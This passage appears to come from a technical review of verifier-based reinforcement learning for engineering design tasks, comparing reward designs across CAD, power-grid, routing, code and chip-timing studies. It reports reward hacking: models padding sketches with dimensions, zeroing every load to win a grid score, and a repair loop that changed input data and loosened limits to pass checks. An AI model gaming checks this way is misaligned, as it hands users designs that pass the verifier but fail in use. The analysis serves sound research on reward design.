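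The verifier is the solver in Autodesk Fusion, a commercial CAD program, which takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for an average sketch. A sketch counts as distorted if solving it moves any part into a different cell of a 4 × 4 grid. The reward for a valid answer is

reward = share of curves fixed + share of points fixed − 0.25 if the sketch is distorted

Redundant or unsolvable answers get −1, and other failures get −0.5. During training, Casey and colleagues also penalised the tokens of each relation or dimension that the solver had to drop. Unlike a GRPO advantage, this penalty applies only to the part of the answer that caused the problem.

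The second task comes from power engineering. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-guided Fine-tuned LLM-based Framework*, trained Qwen3-8B to design feeders, the local networks that distribute electricity to customers. The prompt might ask for a rural grid with a given number of loads and generators, and the model writes a JSON file that lists the buses, generators and lines. The verifier runs four checks in order:

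1. The file is valid JSON with the right number of columns.
2. Exactly one bus is the slack bus, which makes up any difference between supply and demand, and no pure load bus appears in the list of generators.
3. Every bus connects to the rest of the grid.
4. A power flow solver finds a solution.

If a feeder fails a check, the evaluation stops and the feeder keeps only the points it has already earned. The full reward is

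reward = w₁ × structure score + w₂ × voltage quality × intent score − penalty for an empty grid

The structure score comes from the four checks. The intent score measures how well the layout matches the request, for example whether a rural grid is free of loops. Voltage quality runs from 0 to 1, so a feeder with the right layout but a voltage quality of 0.5 gets half the intent reward. Zhou and colleagues do not give the two weights.

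This task is easier than the one Bernier and colleagues set, because the solver finds the voltages and the model only has to describe a grid that has a solution.

Haddad and Seibel (2026), in *Codified collaboration*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on functional decomposition, an early step in product design. Given a product's name, such as "toaster", the model writes a graph of functions that store, guide, convert, add or separate flows of material, energy and information. The graph must be in one piece, and each function must have the right number of connections. An "add" function, for example, needs two inputs and one output.

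The reward is zero for an unparsable answer. A parsable graph earns a base amount, plus more for each function and connection. The verifier subtracts points for each function with the wrong connections and for each disconnected part. It adds one bonus if the graph is in one piece and another if it also has no errors. Any violation also reduces the total by a factor, so partly correct graphs don't earn too much.

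The closest case in operations research is Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on seven routing, graph and scheduling problems. One of them, the orienteering problem, asks for a route that collects as many prizes as possible within a distance limit. Its reward is the sum of five parts:

| Part of the reward | Value |
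|---|---|
| The answer is readable | 0.2 |
| The route starts at the depot | 0.1 |
| The route visits no place twice | 0.2 |
| The route is within the distance limit | 0.5 |
| Solution quality | prizes collected ÷ prizes in the reference solution |

The distance limit has the largest weight of any constraint because models easily violate it. Three of the seven problems have only one constraint besides the format, so there is almost no way to divide their feasibility reward among constraints.

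### Feasibility before and after training

The table compares the four studies. The "before" figures are for models already trained to imitate correct answers, except for the function graphs, where the starting model had no task-specific training. The last column lists any experiment that changed the reward.

| Study | Answer | Verifier | Model | Feasible before | Feasible after | Changes to the reward |
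|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | Relations and dimensions | CAD solver | Vitruvion, built for sketches | 33.3% | 83.6% | Penalties added for excess dimensions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Power feeder | Rules and power flow solver | Qwen3-8B | 71.0% | 89.5% | Some parts removed |
| Haddad and Seibel | Function graph | Rules | Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 100% | None |
| Jiang and colleagues, orienteering | Route | Rules | Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 92% | None |
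| Jiang and colleagues, deliveries | Routes | Rules | Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 80% | None |
| Jiang and colleagues, five other problems | Routes, sets and schedules | Rules | Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 94.4% | None |

These gains are good evidence that training with a verifier helps. They are weaker evidence about the reward's design, because in each case the researchers added a verifier, a reward and reinforcement learning together.

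Casey and colleagues tested the widest range of training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own successful answers. The last three rows of the next table show policy-gradient methods, which use the reward to update the model directly.

| Training | Sketch fully fixed | Not distorted | Feasible | Feasible at least once in eight attempts |
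|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 92.2% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.2% | 92.5% | 33.3% | 42.6% |
| DPO | 64.9% | 87.6% | 59.4% | 68.3% |
| Expert iteration | 71.7% | 85.5% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| ReMax | 79.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% | 65.9% |
| GRPO | 91.6% | 88.3% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| RLOO | 93.1% | 89.2% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The study's best model fully fixes 93% of sketches, but it distorts some of them, so its feasibility rate is about ten points lower. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. ReMax fixes more sketches than expert iteration, but it distorts so many that fewer of its answers are feasible.

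The three policy-gradient methods differ mainly in what they compare each reward with. ReMax uses the reward of the answer the model produces when it always picks the most likely token. RLOO uses the average reward of the other answers in the group, and GRPO uses the average of the whole group. In a group of eight, an answer's reward is always 8/7 as far from the average of the other seven as it is from the group's average. Casey and colleagues also standardised RLOO's advantages within each group, as GRPO does, so the two methods' similar performance is unsurprising.

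In training with a second network that predicted the solver's result, the predicted score rose steadily while the actual share of fixed curves fell. This is a strong argument for using the solver itself, though doing so takes a lot of compute. One pass through the training data took about three days on eight H100 GPUs, and about half of that time went to running the solver and converting its inputs.

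On the function graphs, much of the improvement was in formatting. Only 18% of the untrained model's answers had the correct format, and 4% were free of errors, so about 22% of the correctly formatted graphs were error-free. Training increased the share of answers with the correct format by a factor of 5.6, and the share of those that were error-free by a factor of 4.5. The final score was perfect on 50 products, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

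Supervised fine-tuning on 257 correct graphs reached only 52%. This is a weak baseline because reinforcement learning used far more computation. The 250 reinforcement learning updates took about two hours, while one pass through the 257 examples would take about 36 seconds. More examples might have closed part of the gap between the two methods.

The feeder study provides sound evidence that GRPO improves on supervised fine-tuning, raising the share of feeders that met every constraint from 71.0% to 89.5%. Zhou and colleagues do not state how many feeders they tested, but even with 100, that rise would be more than three standard errors. GRPO's apparent lead of 1.6 points over DPO is unreliable because the DPO results are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues report that 87.9% of feeders met every constraint with DPO but only 84.0% met the generator limits, which are among those constraints,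 so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### Which constraints improved

Nearly all of Jiang and colleagues' gains came on the two problems where the fine-tuned model tended to slightly exceed a limit. It planned prize-collecting routes that were a little too long and delivery routes that slightly overloaded the vehicles. Reinforcement learning brought the answers back within the limits. On the other five problems, the feasibility rate rose by at most three percentage points, which could be due to chance even with 300 test instances per problem.

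The separate rewards probably contributed little to this result. If all eight rollouts in a group are readable, start at the depot and visit no place twice, those three parts of the reward cancel, as the voltage limits did on the power grid. Only the reward for prizes and a pass-or-fail check on the distance limit remain. Most infeasible answers broke only a numerical limit, so many groups must have been close to this case.

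A graded score might have done harm here. With an exponential score and T = 0.1, a route that is 1% too long would keep 90% of the credit for the distance limit. It would lose only 0.05 points, and collecting 5% more prizes would make up for that unless a gate withheld the reward for prizes. A sharp cut-off is useful when a model's main fault is slightly overstepping a limit.

It is unclear whether Jiang and colleagues used such a gate. Their formula gives a reward for solution quality to any readable answer, but they later write that infeasible answers get none. The difference is large for the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points that touches every edge of a graph. The quality reward is 1/(1 + gap), where the gap is the relative difference in size from the reference solution. If the reference has 20 points, an infeasible answer with one point has a gap of −0.95.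 Without the gate, it would get a quality reward of 20, compared with 1 for a feasible answer that matches the reference size. Yet 98% of the trained model's answers were feasible, which suggests that training did use the gate.

In the feeder study, the constraint that improved most was the generators' capacity limits, although the reward that Zhou and colleagues describe has no term for them. The share of solvable feeders that stayed within those limits rose from 83.0% to 95.7%. The gain must be a side effect, perhaps of better voltages or layouts. Per-constraint results can therefore mislead a practitioner about which part of a reward is working.

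The structure score probably had little influence on training. Before GRPO, about 94% of the feeders were readable and had a power flow solution. If the rollouts were independent, all four in a group would have passed these checks about 78% of the time. In those groups the structure score cancels, and the rollouts differ only in the product of voltage quality and intent. Consistent with this, the share of buses with acceptable voltages rose from 82.5% to 93.5%.

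In the CAD experiments, the penalty for breaking a hard constraint was too small. A fully fixed but distorted sketch earns a reward of 1.75, while an undistorted sketch with 85% of its curves and points fixed earns 1.70. Adding a relation that distorts the drawing therefore raises the reward whenever it fixes more than about an eighth of the curves and points. The share of undistorted sketches fell from 92.5% to 89.2% with RLOO and to 75.8% with ReMax. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because a sketch with more relations can distort in more ways.

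### Designs that pass the checks but are poor

In three of the studies, the models found designs that satisfied the verifier but were of little use to an engineer.

The CAD model learned to add far too many dimensions. A dimension can't distort a sketch, so adding one is a safe way to fix a point in place. After training with RLOO, the model added an average of 19.5 dimensions and 6.7 relations per sketch, compared with about one dimension and 6.5 relations in the dataset's human-made sketches. Sketches with so many dimensions are hard to edit because changing one measurement doesn't update the others.

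Casey and colleagues asked five professional designers to compare answers from different models for 30 sketches, leaving out distorted ones. The designers preferred the RLOO model's answers to the supervised model's only 17% of the time, although the RLOO model's feasibility rate was two and a half times as high. They preferred the expert iteration model's answers to the RLOO model's 94% of the time.

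The researchers then added two penalties to the reward, one for the total number of relations and dimensions and one for the proportion that were dimensions. The new model added 3.7 dimensions and 11.5 relations per sketch, and the designers preferred it to the original RLOO model 92% of the time. But the share of fully fixed sketches dropped from 93.1% to 72.8%. The designers rated the new model about the same as the expert iteration model, which was trained without these penalties.

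When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty for empty grids, the feeder model earned a high score by setting every load to zero, which produced a useless grid that delivered no power. Even with the full reward, many parameters of the generated feeders fell outside the usual engineering ranges. A language model that judged the feeders against design standards gave them an average of 4.19 out of 10. The average rose to 8.05 after another agent revised them, but the same underlying model did both the revising and the judging, using the same rules.

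Haddad and Seibel's verifier has a more basic gap, because none of its rules refers to the requested product. A valid graph for a waffle maker would earn the same reward if the prompt had asked for an oven. The trained model produced very similar graphs for those two products, and its graphs became steadily less varied as the reward rose.

After training, the model wrote simple graphs, and at most two of the 50 contain a loop. Together the graphs have 964 functions and 916 connections. Joining 964 functions into 50 graphs, each in one piece, takes at least 914 connections, which leaves only two that could create loops. The rules allow loops, and designers need them to show feedback, but each extra connection creates another chance of an error.

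Twelve people with graduate-level engineering training rated graphs for ten products without knowing who or what had made them. On a five-point scale, the logic of the trained model's graphs scored 3.32, compared with 3.01 for the supervised model's graphs and 3.27 for students' graphs. GPT-4o's graphs scored 3.38 even though only 16% of them passed every rule, so a graph evidently could make sense to an engineer without passing all the rules.

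Separate reward terms make these problems easier to fix, because the reward designer can add a penalty without rebuilding the rest of the reward. But the designer has to notice the problem first, and can't do so from the verifier's scores.

### Would a pass-or-fail reward have been enough?

Function graphs had the lowest feasibility rate at the start of training, at 4%. At that rate, only about a third of groups of ten rollouts would contain a feasible graph if the rollouts were independent. After 100 updates, 58% of the graphs were error-free, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given a useful training signal from then on. Partial credit may have sped up the early stage, but Haddad and Seibel did not train a model without partial credit.

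In the CAD study, the supervised model failed all eight attempts on 57.4% of the test sketches. Reinforcement learning started from this model and used the same group size and sampling temperature, so a pass-or-fail reward would initially have given no signal on more than half of such sketches. This need for partial credit isn't obvious from the model's overall feasibility rate of 33.3%. If its answers were independent, only about 4% of groups of eight would contain no feasible answer.

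The 8% threshold for switching to a pass-or-fail reward therefore works only if problems are similar in difficulty. When some are easy for the model and others nearly impossible, the average feasibility rate doesn't show how many groups give no training signal. Counting those groups directly is more reliable and takes only a few hundred prompts, with one group of rollouts for each.

Partial credit could help in the CAD study because rollouts that all fail can still differ in their shares of fixed curves and points. Expert iteration gives some idea of how much partial credit could add, since it uses a pass-or-fail signal, keeping only answers that are fully fixed, solvable and free of redundancies. It raised the feasibility rate from 33.3% to 64.1%, while the policy-gradient methods with partial credit reached up to 83.6%.

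The remaining 19.5 points have several possible causes. RLOO learned from fresh answers throughout training, while expert iteration generated its data in only two rounds. RLOO's reward also included the penalty for distortion, which expert iteration's filter did not account for. ReMax had the same partial credit as RLOO but did no better than expert iteration, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the reward in that comparison.

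Casey and colleagues also report that training collapsed when they used PPO with a reward from the solver at the end of each answer, and they blame the scarcity of successful answers. RLOO and GRPO also receive the solver's main reward only at the end, so this result doesn't test splitting the reward either. When they blocked the model from choosing invalid relations, learning got worse with every reinforcement learning algorithm they tried. They suggest that the model lost useful negative examples. A designer who restricts the output format to prevent errors should check that training still works.

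For feeders and routes, a pass-or-fail reward might have worked about as well. Both models already produced feasible answers more than half the time, although some problems may again have been much harder than others. Zhou and colleagues found that performance fell when they removed parts of the feeder reward. But removing the empty-grid penalty also removed the check for empty grids, so the resulting failure shows that the check was necessary. A pass-or-fail reward with the same check would also have ruled out empty grids.

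## Results when the model writes code for a solver or checker

The models in the previous section wrote their designs directly. A model can instead write the constraints as code and use a solver to find an answer. The reward then has to score the code, because a solver enforces only the constraints in the code.

### What a solver can guarantee

When a model writes code for a solver, it translates the request into variables, constraints and an objective, and the solver does the arithmetic that the models failed at in the power-grid study. If the code states every constraint correctly, any answer the solver returns is feasible to within a small tolerance. Many solvers can also prove that an answer is the best possible, or that no feasible answer exists.

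The risk is that the model leaves out a constraint or invents one. Suppose a customer wants the lightest beam that meets the stress and deflection limits from the first section. A correct program returns a cross-section of about 2.35 × 3.33 inches, which weighs 222 pounds. Three faulty programs would go wrong in different ways:

- If the program omits the deflection limit, the solver returns a beam that weighs 218 pounds and sags 17% too far. Whenever an omission improves the optimum, the solver's answer must break the missing constraint.
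- If the program invents a minimum width of 3 inches, the solver returns a usable beam that weighs 240 pounds.
- If the program omits the stress limit, the solver returns the correct beam. With these loads, every beam that meets the deflection limit has a stress below 39,500 psi, so the limit of 40,000 psi makes no difference.

Training pipelines commonly check a program by comparing its optimal value with a reference. This would catch the first two errors, which give 218 and 240 pounds instead of 222, but not the third. GRPO would then reinforce a program that returns an unsafe beam when a customer asks for a steel that yields at 35,000 psi.

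### A correct optimum with an unusable answer

The optimal value can be right even when the answer is useless. In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) study this problem in vehicle routing, where the model writes code for the commercial solver Gurobi. In one of their layouts, six customers stand at the corners of a regular hexagon and the depot is at the midpoint of one side. If each side is 20 kilometres long, one van can serve everyone by driving 120 kilometres round the hexagon.

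The code needs a rule against subtours, which are closed loops that never pass through the depot. Without it, the solver could return three loops, each going back and forth between two neighbouring customers. A van starting at the depot could not drive these loops, but each is 40 kilometres long, so the total is again 120 kilometres. No other combination of loops is shorter, so the faulty program's optimum matches the reference.

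Constraint errors are fairly common, even in code from strong models. Luo and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to write training examples. Of 7,347 programs with the correct optimum, 550 (7.5%) failed a closer check of their constraints. Of these, 450 omitted a constraint, most often the rule against subtours or the requirement to visit every customer. The other 100 added a restriction that excluded a valid plan, usually through the distance or capacity limits.

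### Testing one constraint at a time

The closer check, which Luo and colleagues call constraint injection, tests a program with plans whose feasibility is already known:

1. Construct one plan that meets every constraint.
2. Change it to make several faulty plans, each of which breaks one type of constraint.
3. For each plan, replace the program's objective with a constant and add equations that fix the routes to those in the plan.
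4. Run the solver to find out whether the program's own constraints allow the plan.

The program must accept the valid plan and reject every faulty one. If it rejects the valid plan, it contains a constraint that the problem doesn't have. If it accepts a faulty plan, it lacks the constraint that the plan breaks. On the hexagon, if it accepts a plan with a loop that misses the depot, it lacks the rule against subtours.

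Each faulty plan breaks only one type of constraint. If a plan broke two, a program that enforced only one of them would still reject it, and the missing constraint would go undetected. The added equations also keep each route on a single vehicle, because the solver could otherwise repair an overloaded route by splitting it between vehicles.

A new plan is often not enough to break a numerical limit, because the original limit may leave too much slack. In one example, two vans carry loads of 14.5 and 16.1. Moving a customer changes the loads to 18.0 and 12.6, and the test sets the capacity at 17.48 so that only the second plan is overloaded. In the beam example, no beam can break only the stress limit with the original numbers, but if the tester lowers that limit to 30,000 psi, beam B breaks it and no other.

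Luo and colleagues use the tests first to filter the examples for supervised fine-tuning and then as part of the GRPO reward:

reward = 0.2 if the program builds a valid model + 0.5 if its optimum matches + 0.3 × share of tests passed

Suppose a problem has four tests, one with a valid plan and three with faulty ones. A correct program gets a reward of 1, and the hexagon program without the subtour rule gets 0.925. Without the last term, which scores the tests, both would get 0.7. If seven programs in a group of eight are correct and one omits the rule, the faulty program gets an advantage of −2.65. Without the test term, all eight rewards would be equal, and GRPO would have no differences to learn from.

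The signal is weaker in mixed groups. If one program is correct, one omits the rule, and two have the wrong optimum and pass three tests each, the advantages are +1.13, +0.86, −1.00 and −1.00. GRPO reinforces the program that omits the rule almost as strongly as the correct one. Awarding the 0.5 only to programs that pass every test would prevent this.

The tests also give partial credit to a program with contradictory constraints. Such a program rejects every plan, so it passes all three tests with faulty plans and earns 0.425. Luo and colleagues report no such behaviour, and the average reward reached about 0.94 late in training. A designer could still remove the risk by giving credit for rejecting faulty plans only if the program accepts the valid one.

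### How much the tests improved the code

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to produce VRPCoder, first on 6,797 verified examples and then with GRPO on 716 problems. To select the 716, they sampled six rollouts per problem and discarded problems whose six rollouts all received the same reward. The table shows the share of 700 test problems that each version solved, with and without constraint injection.

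| Training | Familiar problem types (310) | New combinations (66) | Written by experts (74) | Other benchmarks (250) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no injection | 91.6% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 79.6% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning with injection | 92.3% | 89.4% | 82.4% | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| Then GRPO, no injection | 94.2% | 93.9% | 91.9% | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Then GRPO with injection | 96.1% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 88.0% | 93.0% |

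The untrained model solved 0.6% of the problems. VRPCoder came close to the 95.0% solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a far larger model that was one of its two teachers.

With injection, the final model solves 28 more of the 700 problems, a lead of four points, or about 2.6 standard errors. Of those 28 problems, 19 are in the set from other benchmarks. Most of the lead existed before GRPO began. The model fine-tuned on the filtered examples already solved 20 more problems than the one fine-tuned on the unfiltered examples, which included the 550 faulty programs. GRPO then added 32 solved problems with the tests in the reward and 24 without them. The benefit of including the tests in the reward is therefore about eight problems in 700, and even that comparison is imperfect because the version without injection was trained on a different set of 855 problems.

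Changing the weights made a modest difference. Luo and colleagues fixed the weight for building a valid model at 0.2 and tried four ways to divide the remaining weight between the optimum and the tests. Results ranged from 90.7%, when the tests had a weight of 0.5, to 93.0% with the weights above. The 93.0% may be slightly too high, since it is the best of four results on the same test problems.

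The evaluation also counts a program as a solution if its optimal value matches the reference, so the 93.0% may include programs that omit a constraint. Injection was meant to correct this same weakness. Running the tests on the final programs would show whether the model learned to write complete constraint sets, which could be a larger benefit than the gain in matching optima. Luo and colleagues leave this to future work.

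### Constraint types that the model never gets right

In chip design, engineers write a circuit's timing constraints as scripts in a format called Synopsys Design Constraints (SDC). A script defines the clocks, the delays of signals that enter or leave the circuit, and exceptions to the default rule that a signal must arrive within one clock cycle. A script can run without errors and still omit a clock or apply an exception to the wrong part of the circuit.

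Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SDCoder*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write these scripts. Their verifier loads each script into OpenSTA, an open-source timing analyser, exports the constraints that result and compares them one by one with those of a reference script. GRPO uses four rewards:

| Reward | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Command acceptance | 0.25 | Share of commands that run without errors or warnings |
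| Agreement with the reference | 1 | Missing and extra constraints, averaged over types of command |
| Exceptions | 1 | Missing and extra exceptions, with a heavier penalty for extra ones |
| Pair consistency | 0.5 | Whether answers to two related prompts differ as they should, for example when one prompt halves every time |

Zou and colleagues standardise each reward within the group before applying the weights, as GDPO does, but they describe no further normalisation over the batch. Averaging over command types prevents a type with many constraints from dominating the agreement reward.

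The penalty for exceptions is uneven because leaving out a requested exception and adding an unrequested one have different consequences. One common exception, a false path, removes a signal's route from the timing check. If the model leaves out a false path that the specification includes, the tool may report a violation that doesn't matter, which an engineer can investigate. If the model adds one that nobody requested, the tool skips a route that may be too slow and gives no warning. An invented exception therefore makes the timing check too lenient, unlike an invented constraint in a routing program, which makes the answer too restrictive.

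After GRPO, the number of scripts that wrongly removed or relaxed a check fell from 18 to 12 out of 140. Zou and colleagues did not train a model with equal penalties, so the uneven penalty may not be the cause of the drop.

A script that the verifier can't evaluate, for example because the model cut it short, gets a fixed advantage of −1. This may be too mild, because a script that loads but is the worst of its group of four on every reward could get an advantage of about −4.8. Training could therefore discourage a poor script more strongly than an unusable one. GRPO reduced the number of scripts that stopped OpenSTA with an error only from 32 to 31, but this could also be because the model tends to invent commands for unfamiliar constraints.

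The test set has 100 general tasks and 40 that require rare types of constraint. A script passes only if its exported constraints match the reference completely.

| Model | General tasks passed (of 100) | Rare-type tasks passed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 81 | 0 |
| After GRPO | 84 | 4 |
| After GRPO and added reference scripts | 87 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 72 | 22 |

GRPO alone barely helped on the rare types. During a longer GRPO run, the share of correct constraints on one task rose from 22% to 89%, but the script still failed because of one wrong multicycle path, an exception that gives a signal several clock cycles to arrive. The model wrote none of the 32 multicycle paths in the rare-type tasks correctly, either after 289 more training steps or with a learning rate five times as high.

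Zou and colleagues sampled 512 further scripts for tasks with multicycle paths and found no correct one, so a separate reward for multicycle paths would have been the same for every rollout, as in groups where every answer fails. Clock groups, which mark clocks whose interactions need no timing check, were correct in 6 of 1,856 samples. Extra GRPO training raised the number of correct clock groups from 0 to 13 of 32, so GRPO could reinforce correct answers even when they were very rare.

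Zou and colleagues scored each type of constraint separately and found three that the model reproduced less than 5% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on 850 complete scripts containing these types, mixed with earlier training data, and it passed 39 rare-type tasks. It passed 23 when trained on the same number of randomly chosen scripts, and 31 when trained on scripts from tasks it had failed for any reason. Separate scores were therefore useful for choosing training data, even where GRPO could not learn from them.

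There is less evidence that the details of the reward mattered. In earlier validation tests, rewarding only command acceptance raised the number of passes from 37 to 60 or 61. Two other, more elaborate rewards did about as well. None of the three used the full set of four rewards.

### Training without a separate reward for each constraint

Two other systems show how far training can go without separate GRPO rewards. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write optimisation programs over as many as eight turns. The model can run its code, read error messages and solver output, and revise the program before it answers. The reward is

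reward = 0.1 if the response contains the tags for running code + 0.2 if the scorer can extract the final program + 1 if the optimal value matches

No part of the reward depends on individual constraints. The model has access to information on whether the solver found a feasible answer, but this doesn't change the reward.

PEARL's trained model averaged 69.7% accuracy across eight benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for the untrained model with the same tools and number of turns. Lu and colleagues also retrained an earlier method, SIRL, using the same problems and 7-billion-parameter base model. SIRL's reward depends on whether a complete program runs, is feasible and has the correct optimum. In this comparison, PEARL averaged 67.9% and SIRL 57.2%. The result doesn't show that PEARL's simpler reward is itself better, because PEARL's model could also test and revise its work.

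After training, fewer of PEARL's failures came from code that would not run, and a larger share from programs with the wrong optimum. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a program with missing or extra constraints can still earn the full reward, but they did not measure how often this happens. The 7.5% rate for routing code suggests this could be common, though many of their problems are simpler.

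Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AeroTherm-GPT*, use preferences instead of GRPO. Their model writes simulation code for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. The code must pass five checks in order: units, physical limits, numerical stability, execution and a record of sources. Training uses DPO on three kinds of pairs:

- A program that passes every check is better than one that fails.
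- A program after a repair is better than the same program before it.
- A program with less severe violations is better than one with more severe violations.

Qiao and colleagues call this constraint-decomposed training, but DPO still trains the model on one preference between two whole programs. The repair pairs come closest to providing a separate signal for each constraint, because the two programs differ mainly in the repaired part.

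DPO raised the share of tasks that passed all five checks from 78.4% to 88.7%, and the share that passed at the first attempt from 31.2% to 52.1%. Qiao and colleagues did not test DPO with only ordinary pass-or-fail pairs, so the benefit of the other two kinds of pairs is unknown. The results for individual checks are also hard to interpret, because the reported rate for numerical constraints without DPO (61.3%) is lower than the reported rate for passing every check (78.4%).

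In one of their examples, one mistake counted as several violations, as in the project plans of *ConstraintBench*. The code gave a material's thermal conductivity as 2,150 watts per metre-kelvin instead of 21.5, which failed the checks on units, physical limits and stability, and then made the simulation diverge. A repair procedure that started with the last symptom made eight changes without finding the cause, while one that started with the units check fixed everything in one step.

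### Constraints that the verifier doesn't check

Splitting a reward into more parts doesn't make the verifier check more constraints. If the verifier doesn't test a constraint, breaking it doesn't lower a program's score, and the model may break it whenever that makes another part of the reward easier to earn. Gaps of this kind allowed the collapsed geometric figures and the programs written only to collect partial credit described in earlier sections.

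Luo and colleagues' verifier is careful, but its tests do not cover every rule about depots, or errors that appear only when several constraints interact. They also can't test penalties for late deliveries, because a late delivery worsens a plan's objective value without making the plan infeasible. Only the comparison of optimal values can catch these errors, and only when they change the optimum. Extending the method beyond routing would require experts to write new templates and new ways to break each type of constraint.

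A verifier can be too strict as well as too lenient. AeroTherm-GPT failed on 2.4% of tasks because its library had no rules for an unusual material, and on 3.1% because its physical limits were too narrow for extreme heating. A training reward that used overly narrow limits would discourage correct designs.

When a verifier compares an answer with a reference, errors in the reference cause errors in the reward. Zou and colleagues checked that specifications and reference scripts agreed, and discarded examples that failed. In the latest round, 1,028 of 11,901 candidate designs passed. Without this filter, training on public scripts could reward the model for reproducing the scripts' mistakes.

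A verifier can be tested in the same way as a model's code. Zou and colleagues altered reference scripts to make 386 incorrect ones, for example with wrong clock periods or extra false paths, and confirmed that their scorer rejected them all. For a beam verifier, a designer could prepare at least one design for each requirement in the specification that breaks only that requirement. If the verifier accepts one of these designs, a check is missing. A few unusual but valid designs would reveal limits that are too strict.

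### Returning violations without training

A team can also use a verifier without training the language model. *EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides an engineering problem among five agents, all based on the same language model. They analyse the problem, model it in code, verify that model, run the solver and evaluate the result. When something fails, a coordinator selects an agent to fix it. A missing capacity limit might go back to the agent that writes the code, and a misread number to the one that analyses the problem.

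The verifying agent compares the code with the original problem before the solver runs. It checks for a wrong objective, missing physical laws and inconsistent data, and describes each error in words. GRPO reduces the same information to a number that is never part of the model's input. A written description can identify the violated constraint and the line that caused it, but the correction applies only to the current problem.

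The agents are meant to prevent four types of error: vague models that no solver could run, changes to the given data, violations of physical laws, and extra constraints that leave no feasible answer. Changing the data is a particular danger in any repair loop. In the heat-shield example, the failed repair procedure cut the heat load by 20% and relaxed the physical limits to try to make the simulation pass.

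The table shows the feasibility rate on 53 problems. Programs checked the numbers and constraints, and human experts confirmed the results.

| Language model | Best earlier agent | EngiAgent, fixed order of steps | EngiAgent with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8% | 39.6% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 67.9% | 75.5% |

The earlier agents are weak baselines because their developers built them for other tasks, such as data science. Comparing the two versions of EngiAgent is fairer, though the coordinator leads by only four to nine problems. Removing the verifying agent greatly reduced feasibility with GPT-4o. All three language models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that the agents correct.

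The verifying agent is a language model, so it can overlook a violation. In the same study, language-model graders often gave high marks to well-written solutions that broke a constraint. It is safer to use a program for any check that a program can perform.

Repair at run time adds to the cost of every problem. With GPT-4o, EngiAgent cost $0.51 per problem, against $0.02 for a single direct answer. Training costs more up front but can reduce later repairs. In AeroTherm-GPT, a basic repair loop raised the success rate by 29.9 percentage points. Preference training then added 11.5 points and cut the average number of repairs per task from 1.31 to 0.58.

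## Testing whether decomposition caused the improvement

Most of the gains in the earlier sections have several possible causes. To isolate the effect of giving each constraint its own reward, a practitioner has to train copies of one model that differ only in the reward, then test them on enough problems to tell a real gain from chance.

### Six rewards, one change at a time

Every version below gives the same bonus for a feasible answer. The table shows what each version adds and which comparison isolates its effect. In the table, r is a scaled residual and T is the temperature of the exponential score.

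| Version | Reward besides the bonus | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | Nothing | Untrained model | Training with a verifier |
| Fraction | Share of checks passed | Pass-or-fail | Partial credit |
| Graded | Mean of exp(−r/T) | Fraction | Size of each violation |
| One norm | exp(−√(sum of r²)/T) | Graded | Separate scores or one total |
| Separate normalisation | Graded scores, standardised before adding | Graded | Order of adding and standardising |
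| Adaptive weights | The same scores, with multipliers | Separate normalisation | Adjusting weights during training |

All six versions need the same starting model, prompts, number of rollouts, answer length limit and verifier. The verifier should reject degenerate designs, to avoid the ambiguity in the PyGeoX results. The one-norm version needs its own T, chosen so that, on the untrained model's answers, its scores vary about as much as the graded scores. Otherwise the bonus would count for more in one version than in the other.

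Under separate normalisation, feasibility needs its own reward, weighted to match the bonus's initial influence in the graded version. The weight matters in practice. Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why* that standardising each of a search agent's rewards separately gave worse results, and attributes this to the reward for correct answers losing influence. Giving correctness more weight might have improved the results.

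Because GDPO also standardises advantages over the whole batch, the other versions should do the same. The best learning rate may still differ between rewards, so each version should get the same number of trial runs to tune it.

A seventh version with random rewards is a useful control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used one when training a model to reason in Greek. Reinforcement learning with the real rewards cut the share of answers that ignored the requested format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards left it about the same. If random rewards had produced a similar improvement, the content of the reward could not have been the cause.

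### What to measure

The main measure should be the feasibility rate, with unparsable answers counted as failures. The practitioner should choose it before training starts, because anyone who chooses afterwards can usually find a measure that favours their preferred method. For example, Verma compared four ways to stabilise training and found that one had the highest validation accuracy at a given step, while another reached the highest training reward.

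Each constraint's pass rate, as a share of all answers, shows which constraints account for a gain. If graded scores raise the feasibility rate but the hardest constraint's pass rate doesn't change, the model may only be making fewer formatting mistakes. The share of groups whose rewards are all equal helps explain a failed run.

Objective quality is harder to compare fairly, because a better model also solves harder problems. Suppose one model finds feasible designs for 35 problems, with costs averaging 2% above the lowest possible. A second model does equally well on those 35 and also solves six harder ones at 8% above the lowest possible cost. Its average is 2.9%, so it looks worse although it is at least as good on every problem. Comparing costs only on problems that both models solved avoids this.

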